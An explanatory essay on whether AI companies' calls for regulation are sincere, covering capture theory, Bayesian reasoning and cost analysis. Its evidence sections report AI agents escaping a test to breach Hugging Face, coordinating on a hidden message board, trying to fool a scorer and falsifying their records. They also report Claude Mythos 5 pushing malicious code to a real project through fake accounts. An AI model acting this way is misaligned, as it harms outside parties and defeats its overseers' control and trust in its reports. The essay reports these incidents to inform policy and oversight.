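# When AI Companies Ask to Be Regulated: Judging Their Motives and Bargaining With Them

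## What AI companies are asking for and why their motives are disputed

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For several years, their leaders have asked governments to regulate the systems they build and sell. Some lawmakers and commentators consider these requests honest warnings. Others suspect that the companies want rules that would burden their competitors more than themselves.

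### The appeals of 30 November 2026

On Monday 30 November 2026, four years to the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several of these leaders made new appeals within hours of one another, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The most detailed came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt to AI development as both infeasible and undesirable. He wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, which he calls pacing, and he outlined a law with five elements. It would bind frontier companies and leave smaller ones alone. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI, in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, gave the content of each element:

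1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess a new frontier model when they start to train it or to use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or third parties holding a government licence, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
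3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would admit outside safety assessors and give them access like that of an employee.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement. To prevent this, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next generation, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
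5. Pacing the frontier. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Amodei left the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposed no values.

Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Alongside the proposals, he announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the first long stage of development, from November to January. He conceded that the delay was small compared with the pace of the AI race.

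Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, published a memo the same day titled "People must remain in control of the future". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarised its two principles. Developers should observe limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become, and these limits can loosen as confidence in safety grows. Developers should also demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman favour setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, along with other tests. They complained that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and said that its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models had come at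 a "real competitive cost". In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they said shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from losing ground.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, told Axios the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation."

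VandeHei and Allen presented all of this as the industry begging for limits, which describes Amodei far better than the others. He asked for a law that would let officials block a training run. Altman and Brockman emphasized standards that companies would set among themselves, and Diario TI noted that they gave government no specific role. Hassabis backed a principle, and Suleyman did not commit Microsoft to any particular rule in his remark.

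### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, responded the same day. He called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture, meaning the steering of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote. Fixed costs stay the same however much a company sells, so they take a larger share of a small company's income. Sacks added that such rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

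Sacks objected partly to the threshold in a draft bill that Anthropic wrote, which has circulated in Congress since October. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs, the arithmetic steps of training) as a frontier model. Today's leading models use roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times more, according to *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026). Sacks argues that a threshold this low would cover developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

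He had been making versions of this charge for well over a year. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan account in his favor, collects them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked the idea of an industry-funded testing body as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for long queues. Anthropic has long denied the charge, and points to the exemptions for smaller developers in the bills it has supported.

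The November exchange continued an argument Amodei opened on 12 September 2026 with the first *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That essay proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman agreed within hours. Elon Musk, who leads the rival lab xAI, replied "Dario is right", and Hassabis supported the direction. *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, in The Free Press Journal, reported a longer statement from Altman some days later, in which he welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and said that companies need not wait for legislation or antitrust relief before acting. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In early November Altman wrote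 that the need for human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", The Tribune reported in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had kept releasing more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Anthropic and OpenAI defended such releases by saying they had promised only to moderate the pace, not to stop.

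### What the companies had at stake

Anthropic's shares had begun trading on the Nasdaq less than two weeks before Amodei published his second essay. The National reported a price of about $99 during trading on 30 November, up more than 8 per cent on the day. Hot Air, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), put the valuation at the listing at about $1.5 trillion, but the site is hostile to the company and the figure is best treated as approximate. Before the listing, Anthropic had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which, like Microsoft, has been listed for decades. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that xAI had raised $20 billion in a single funding round.

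With this much money involved, almost any rule about who may train which model, and when, moves value from one company to another. Even an essay can do this, as when shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on 30 November after investors read Amodei's remark that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

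It is harder to tell whether a company's commercial interest favors regulation than to tell how large that interest is. A company that delays training loses sales if its rivals carry on, but loses far fewer if the law delays everyone. Both a company that sincerely wants to be careful and one that cares only about its market position therefore have a commercial reason to ask for a binding rule. An observer cannot tell from the request alone which kind of company is making it.

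### Two theories of interested support

The suspicion that Sacks voiced has a long history in economics. Its classic statement is George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Stigler argued that industries generally seek regulation out and shape it for their own benefit, rather than having it imposed on them to protect the public, as was commonly believed at the time. The state can subsidise companies, keep newcomers out, hold back substitute products and fix prices, which companies cannot do for themselves. Politicians go along because an industry with a large stake will organise and offer votes and money, whereas each consumer loses too little to take notice. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had protected the established ones by not allowing a single new company onto the main long-distance routes since the board's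 creation in 1938.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a second party in his article "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). His example was a type of law common in the American South that closes liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such a law because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day each week. The two groups need not meet or like each other. The Baptists supply a reason that politicians can give in public, and the bootleggers have profits to protect and money to spend protecting them.

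Critics of the AI companies borrow from both theories, though Yandle's fits imperfectly. His Baptists and bootleggers are different people, but Amodei could fully believe his warning while Anthropic profits from the rule he proposes, in which case one company would be both Baptist and bootlegger. Neither theory predicts that the moral argument is false. Stigler's implies that legislators should examine clauses that keep newcomers out, and Yandle's explains why such clauses are so often paired with a respectable cause.

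### Three questions in one dispute

The argument over the November appeals mixes three questions that require different evidence: whether the systems are dangerous, whether this particular rule is a good one, and whether this company can be relied on. Sacks has addressed all three, and his answers differ.

He said in May 2025 that loss of control and mass job loss were "legitimate things to worry about", but that the companies had inflated them beyond any evidence. By September 2026 he was telling CBS News that the alarm "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Whether he is right depends on what AI systems can do and how they behave. Tests and incidents are evidence about that, but Anthropic's share price is not. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards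 meant to protect privacy in the coming decades. Cryptographers could examine the attack without first settling Amodei's motives. They noted that it needs an impractical amount of computing power, but took it seriously enough to form an emergency review group.

Whether a rule is good depends on whom it covers, what it costs and whether it reduces the danger. Sacks was less dismissive on these points than his language about capture suggests. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reproduces an October post in which he wrote that some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Anthropic had itself proposed a tighter limit in June. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (The Decoder) describes a framework that would apply only to developers who train models above 10²⁵ FLOPs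 and also meet one of two financial conditions: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A startup that crosses the computing threshold with modest revenue and spending would be exempt under that version but would face substantial obligations under a computing threshold alone, though the danger would be the same in both cases. The drawback of a narrow scope is that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

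Even if the danger is grave, any given rule may still be insufficient. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but they call such laws "wholly incomplete" because the laws don't address the market concentration and surveillance that the AI business depends on. They want Congress to create a new expert agency.

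The third question concerns conduct. On 30 November Sacks asked whether Amodei was "unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for", and contrasted his "high-minded words" with his operatives' "mercenary deeds". This accusation of hypocrisy is hard to reconcile with the accusation of capture. If the essay's proposals would give Anthropic a protected market, its lobbyists ought to be pressing for them, so if they are pressing for something weaker, the proposals may be less profitable than Sacks supposes. Either accusation could be right, but a legislator would have to check the claim of capture against the text of a rule and the claim of hypocrisy against the company's record.

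Other writers support regulation but are wary of the companies asking for it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees more danger than Amodei does, considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, and supports mandatory risk reports. But he doubts that the reports would have much force, and he accuses Anthropic of having already written one safety document for the regulator and another for its own use.

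Sympathetic observers can make the opposite mistake and treat a company's sincerity as evidence that its proposal is sound. VandeHei and Allen ended their column by suggesting that perhaps the public should believe the companies. But even if Amodei is completely sincere, 60 days may not be the right waiting period, and the wrong agency might set the thresholds.

In Yandle's example of the Sunday law, the bootlegger profits because people still drink on Sundays, so his profits are a reason to doubt that the law works. They are not evidence about whether drink ruins families. Likewise, it is useful for legislators examining an AI rule to know who profits from it, but that information is close to useless for finding out what the models can do.

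A lawmaker who receives a proposal like Amodei's has to decide whether the danger justifies a binding rule, whether the proposed rule would reduce that danger without overburdening those who must comply, and how much the scheme would depend on trusting what the company says. If the proposal is worth pursuing but its terms favor the company too much, the lawmaker must also decide whether to reject the company's help or demand something in return.

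## Judging the danger separately from the company's motive

Critics who distrust the companies' reasons for wanting regulation often go on to conclude that the danger is hype. At its strongest, their argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier developers expect to profit from the regulation they ask for.
2. A company in that position would warn of danger whether or not the danger was real.
3. The public knows about the danger mainly because these companies have warned of it.
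4. The public therefore has little reason to believe that the danger is serious.

Freedom Bunker quotes Sacks making a looser version of the argument in May 2025. He said that the fears went beyond the evidence. He then asked why the companies promoted them, and answered that there was "an agenda here that people should be concerned about".

Suppose premise 1 is true. Premise 2 is plausible, though it would be surprising if the truth made no difference to how often companies give warnings. Premise 3 is out of date, because governments, victims of AI incidents and outside researchers now produce their own evidence. But even if all three premises were true, they would support only point 4, which is about the warnings, not the systems. If a warning deserves no weight, a person who hears it should keep whatever belief she had before, not conclude that the systems are safe. A roofer who reports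 a leak stands to earn money from the repair, so the homeowner has good reason not to take his word for it. But she learns nothing about the roof from the size of his fee, and she can check the attic herself. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of its source when the reasons for it can be examined.

Some of the companies' critics avoid this mistake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei believes what he writes, and agreed with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He also argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, but he used this to judge the rule and who should write it, concluding that the industry should not design its own supervision.

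In a comment on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he had previously called regulatory capture the most likely outcome, but still thought that leaving advanced AI unregulated would be worse. He feared that capture would produce a rule that slowed everyone except the big corporations that most needed to slow down. If he was right, capture would leave the public with too little protection from a real danger.

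A company's wish for regulation doesn't prove that its systems are dangerous, either, because a warning about a model's power also advertises the model. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* links to an earlier headline, "Real worry or marketing?", about Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had hacked three companies.

Asking for rules also doesn't show that a company handles its systems safely. In September, the same month as Amodei's first essay on pacing, Anthropic published an analysis of breaches by its own models. In the breach that most concerned the company, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

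In his case for regulation, Amodei claims both that AI is dangerous enough to need a law and that careful developers can make the risks very small. Anthropic profits if people believe either claim, so a lawmaker who distrusts the first because of the company's interests has the same reason to distrust the second. thezvi also complains that Amodei asserts the second claim more than he argues for it.

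### When a motive counts as evidence

A speaker's interest matters when the listener has to rely on the speaker. After one of its models attacked a real software project in a test, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Legislators cannot check that statement, and Anthropic benefits if people believe it, so they can fairly discount it. Cryptographers did not have to rely on the company's word about its new attack on encryption standards, because they could work through the mathematics themselves.

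Motive also matters when a company chooses which facts to release, because a selection of true statements can still mislead. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. A report would have helped researchers but not Microsoft's public image. When a company controls what gets published, its silence about a problem is very weak evidence that the problem does not exist. A company that wanted rules might instead publicise its alarming results and withhold the reassuring ones.

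### A worked example

Probability theory can show how much a company's call for regulation should change anyone's mind. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a legislator starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that frontier AI poses a serious danger. She thinks a company would call for rules with probability 0.8 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.6 if it were not, since it might profit from the rules either way. Imagine 1,000 such cases. In 200 of them the danger is real, and the company calls for rules in 160 of these. In the other 800 there is no serious danger, and the company calls for rules in 480. That makes 640 cases with a call, of which 160 involve real danger:

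P(danger, given the call) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25 per cent

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For the call, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or about 1.3, which is why the legislator's estimate hardly changes. Suppose an independent test then produces a result with a likelihood ratio of 5. The odds of danger after the call were 1 to 3, so multiplying by 5 makes them 5 to 3, a probability of 62.5 per cent.

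Nearly all of that rise comes from the test. A legislator who ignored the call and applied the test result to her original 20 per cent would arrive at about 56 per cent. In this example, the dispute over the company's motives therefore affects the estimate by about seven percentage points.

For the call to count as evidence of safety, companies would have to be more likely to ask for rules when their systems are harmless than when they are dangerous. This could be true, since a company that expected its models to fail a mandatory test would have reason to oppose it, while a company with harmless models could pass at little expense and watch smaller rivals struggle. If the probability of a call were 0.4 when systems are dangerous and 0.6 when they are harmless, a call would lower the legislator's estimate of danger from 20 per cent to about 14. On the same figures, a company's silence would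 raise the estimate to about 27 per cent, so anyone who reasons this way has to treat silence as a warning. The usual complaint is only that companies would call for rules either way, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the estimate at 20 per cent.

The multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Calls for regulation from three companies, each with a ratio of 1.3, would take the legislator from 20 per cent to about 37 per cent if she counted them separately. She should not count them separately, because the companies have similar interests and Altman endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours. For the same reason, she should give a test its full ratio only if its result does not depend on the word of the company that asked for the rule.

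### Evidence that does not rest on a company's word

Several kinds of evidence meet that condition at least in part:

- **Government tests.** The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, which belongs to the British government's technology department, has set models a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reported limits to what Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do as well as its successes, which a tester who merely repeated the company's warnings would have had little reason to do.
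- **Records held by victims and bystanders.** After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, it published its own technical timeline. The security company HiddenLayer found two public repositories where the intruders had left material, listed 547 objects in them and retrieved 510. It took these from public repositories, though it has a commercial interest of its own in drawing attention to attacks.
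- **Experiments on open-weight models.** Developers publish the trained parameters of these models, so researchers can test them without asking. The drawback is that many of the most capable models are not open.
- **Results that others can reproduce,** such as a mathematical proof or a software flaw that the software's maintainers can confirm.
- **Investigations inside a company.** Outsiders whom a company admits can see far more than anyone else, but they also depend on it the most.

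### The Hugging Face breach

The fullest investigation of this last kind concerns the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. OpenAI had been running the agents in a cybersecurity test. The company let in two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. They spent six days on its premises over three visits and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

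In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve hidden data. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small trials.

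The investigators' explanation also differed from OpenAI's first one. In July, as The Decoder reported, OpenAI said its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. It chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope left out how the behavior had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could request data but could not fetch it themselves, and they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR stated that, beyond what it noted, nothing important to its conclusions had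 been removed. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis.

METR was able to check for one obvious way OpenAI could have misled it, which was by withholding transcripts. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the gap, OpenAI added 1,196 chosen by a simpler search. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have hidden much from within the chosen dates unless it also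 altered the stored messages. The check does not cover anything outside those dates.

Hugging Face and HiddenLayer have their own records, so the evidence that the breach happened doesn't rest on OpenAI's word. But the account of why the agents did it comes almost entirely from transcripts that OpenAI handed over.

Karpf doubts that METR is independent enough for such work. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's access to OpenAI was also by invitation. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

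### The British test runs of July 2026

AISI had more control over its evidence, because it ran the agents on its own machines and its own security staff noticed the problem. In July 2026 it asked seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. To measure the most they could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the Mythos 5 runs contained such actions. Together they give these figures:

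| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project that it had apparently mistaken for part of the challenge. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the account that submitted the code thanking a second fake account for its "independent verification". The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

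Willison, a software developer, was not at all surprised that agents with internet access and no filters would attack real targets. AISI conceded that it had written some prompts wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the rules. The 19 actions are weaker evidence than they may seem, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

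AISI could not tell at first whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real, so it replayed the situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often attacked even when it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, the model often claimed on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. According to The Indian Express, the researchers repeatedly edited the model's notes to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

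This work also needed the companies' cooperation. AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, and it can switch off the filters only because the developers treat it as a trusted partner. A company that disliked the results could presumably end the arrangement. But AISI had watched the agents itself, so a company could not easily alter the results, whereas OpenAI could have altered what METR saw. AISI also had its own interests to protect, because its test had exposed the public to the agents. It published a list of its mistakes and said it intended to have METR review the incident.

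Anthropic's separate analysis agreed with AISI's on the main facts. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reported that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The models' training might have improved, or they might have recognised that they were being tested. The first explanation suits a company that sells the newer models, and an outsider with its own access can question it.

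Hot Air gives a broader reason to dismiss such findings, arguing that the people who audit AI companies are so close to Anthropic that they are separate from it only in law. That might be a reason to discount an auditor's praise of Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why a British government body found the worst behavior in Anthropic's own model. One could reply that even a bad result helps Anthropic by strengthening the case for regulation, but someone who takes both good and bad results as proof of the same scheme is no longer learning anything from the tests.

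Experts who accept the findings still disagree about what they mean, for reasons that have little to do with anyone's profits. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute attributed the behavior to the instructions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the testers for not monitoring their agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety research group Apollo Research, took the labs' failure to prevent this behavior despite "multibillion-dollar incentives" as evidence that the problem is hard.

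In the worked example's terms, Mitchell would assign these results a likelihood ratio near 1 as evidence that developers are losing control of their systems, while Hobbhahn would assign a much higher ratio. The best way to settle this would be to run more tests that give agents ordinary tasks and clear instructions, under conditions closer to everyday use.

### Profit from opposing rules

Companies and investors can also make money by preventing regulation. A developer with a model ready to sell gains if no one can delay its release, and an investor in small AI companies gains if those companies have no new duties to meet. Both may find it useful to accuse others of regulatory capture. Some writers on AI policy use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for when an industry raises the fear of capture to defeat a rule that would have restrained it.

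The charge was already common in November 2023, when critics of President Biden's executive order on AI said that government rules would benefit only the largest companies. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* quotes one of them, Steven Sinofsky, who was a board partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, later argued that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand AI's *marginal* risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems.

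A legislator should treat this testimony as she treats Amodei's. If an investor would call the danger exaggerated with probability 0.7 if it were real and 0.8 if it were not, his saying so should lower her probability that it is real from 20 per cent to about 18. Casado's argument deserves an answer on its merits whatever he has invested in, because a rule against a danger that existing software already poses might do little good. The July incidents bear directly on his argument, because ordinary software does not open a second account to vouch for its own code.

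### Industry's influence on the research

If testimony from interested parties on both sides counts for so little, judging the danger depends on independent evidence. Casper and colleagues doubt that much of the evidence is independent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI research conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which Abdalla and Abdalla found that most academic computer scientists in their sample had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

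They fear that industry will use this influence to deny risks and delay action, as companies did over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, industry funded doubtful science and then argued that the evidence was too uncertain to justify a rule. To show how little the language has changed, they print three unattributed passages and invite readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, another from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI bill.

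The parallel is imperfect, because tobacco companies did not warn that cigarettes might kill everyone. An AI company could have reason to exaggerate danger in its research if it wants regulation, and has reason to play danger down if it wants to sell a model. A reader who knows only that industry paid for a study therefore can't tell in which direction it might be biased. The reader has to find out what the funder wanted at the time and whether it could have stopped publication.

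Casper and colleagues also come close to the genetic fallacy themselves. They point out that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had not disclosed ties to companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and several company founders. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, especially where they had to trust the authors' judgment about how strong the evidence was. But the ties have no bearing on whether the article's central claim, that drastic policies should meet a high standard of evidence, is right.

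Casper and colleagues have a better objection to that claim. If companies control the evidence, a government that waits for proof before acting may never receive any. A clean record isn't much comfort either, because the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. They conclude that governments should first adopt rules that produce evidence by requiring companies to make the risks easier for others to identify and study. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to let investigators examine the July breach, and might not have been free to choose which weeks they looked at.

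A legislator who puts the chance of serious danger at 25 per cent could support a duty to report incidents and admit investigators almost as readily as one who puts it at 60 per cent, because the rule's purpose is to find out who is closer to the truth. But complying would cost money, and Sacks's objection about fixed costs applies even to a rule like this.

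## Working out what a company gains from a proposed rule

A regulation can cost a company money and still leave it better off if it costs the company's competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). A dominant company can sell at a loss until its competitors give up, but that is expensive and may never pay off. Raising their costs instead requires no period of losses, and the company gains even if every competitor survives, because higher costs make them charge more or sell less.

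Suppose a rule raises a large company's cost of serving each customer by $2 and its competitors' cost by $5. If the market price then rises by $3, the large company makes $1 more per customer. If the price rises by only $1, it makes $1 less. A rule that hurts competitors more therefore benefits the company only if its prices or sales also rise by enough to cover its own new costs.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that AI companies have a strong motive to use this strategy because competition is hurting them. The technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices for models of a given quality have fallen by roughly 80 per cent since 2023. The institute also warns that the companies know far more about the technology than lawmakers do, and can use that knowledge to shape legal definitions so that the costs fall on others.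 It prefers insurers and private standards bodies to regulation. A legislator who thinks the danger is too serious for that can still follow its advice to read the definitions closely.

### Fixed costs and exemptions

Much of the cost of an AI safety law would be fixed, as Sacks says. Suppose that complying costs every covered company $20 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the law exempts companies below $500 million |
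|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $100 million | 20% | 0 |

The exemption removes the smallest company's burden. But a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the whole $20 million at once, which gives it a reason to put off growing or to sell itself to a larger company. Legislators can reduce this problem by phasing in the duties.

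The percentages don't show that the large company gains, either. A fixed cost does not change what a competitor spends on serving one more customer, so a competitor that stays in business has little reason to raise its prices. The large company gains only if some competitors close or others never start. Anyone who claims that a compliance cost protects the big labs should be able to describe a company it would drive out or keep out of the market.

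### Questions to ask of each clause

A company's gain from a bill is the sum of what it gains and loses from the separate clauses, and these can point in opposite directions. For each clause, a legislator or her staff can ask:

1. Whom does it cover? It helps to write down the names of real companies on either side of the line, and then to ask whether the companies left out are less dangerous or merely smaller.
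2. Which costs are fixed, and which grow with the business? A safety policy takes about as much work to write at a small company as at a large one. Penalties set as a share of revenue grow with the company. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that liability for harm also grows with what a product does, and criticizes Amodei's September essay for proposing audits without mentioning liability.
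3. Which competitors does it hurt, and how? It might raise their costs, delay their products or prohibit their way of doing business.
4. What does the company already do? A duty that it already meets costs it almost nothing, though the same duty may be new and expensive for a competitor.
5. What does it excuse the company from? The answer may lie in a power that the regulator lacks, or in a duty that cannot take effect yet.

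OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law illustrates the last problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed each provision and found that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that nobody has developed yet. Until someone does, a company could support those requirements while giving up very little. A legislator could respond by setting a deadline for the missing standards and imposing a simpler duty until they exist.

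### Rules that fall on a company's customers

Some companies propose rules that would cost them nothing because the duties fall on their customers. A developer of general-purpose models might argue, for instance, that government should regulate how hospitals and banks use AI, but not the models themselves. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to work out what such a rule might do.

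Their model has two companies. A generalist builds an AI system and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer still. Safer products bring in more revenue, which the two companies divide in agreed shares, but each pays for its own safety work. A regulator announces any minimum safety level before either of them starts. In the simplest version, where safety is the only thing that matters to buyers, the profits are:

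Generalist's profit = δrS − c₀g²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rS − c₁(S − g)²

Here S is the safety of the finished product, g is the part the generalist contributed, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and δ is the generalist's share of that revenue. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. Because the contributions are squared, each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

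In an example with invented numbers, r is 4, both cost numbers are 1, and the companies split the revenue equally, though in the full model they bargain over the split. With no rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as the company would earn from it, which happens at 1 unit each. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

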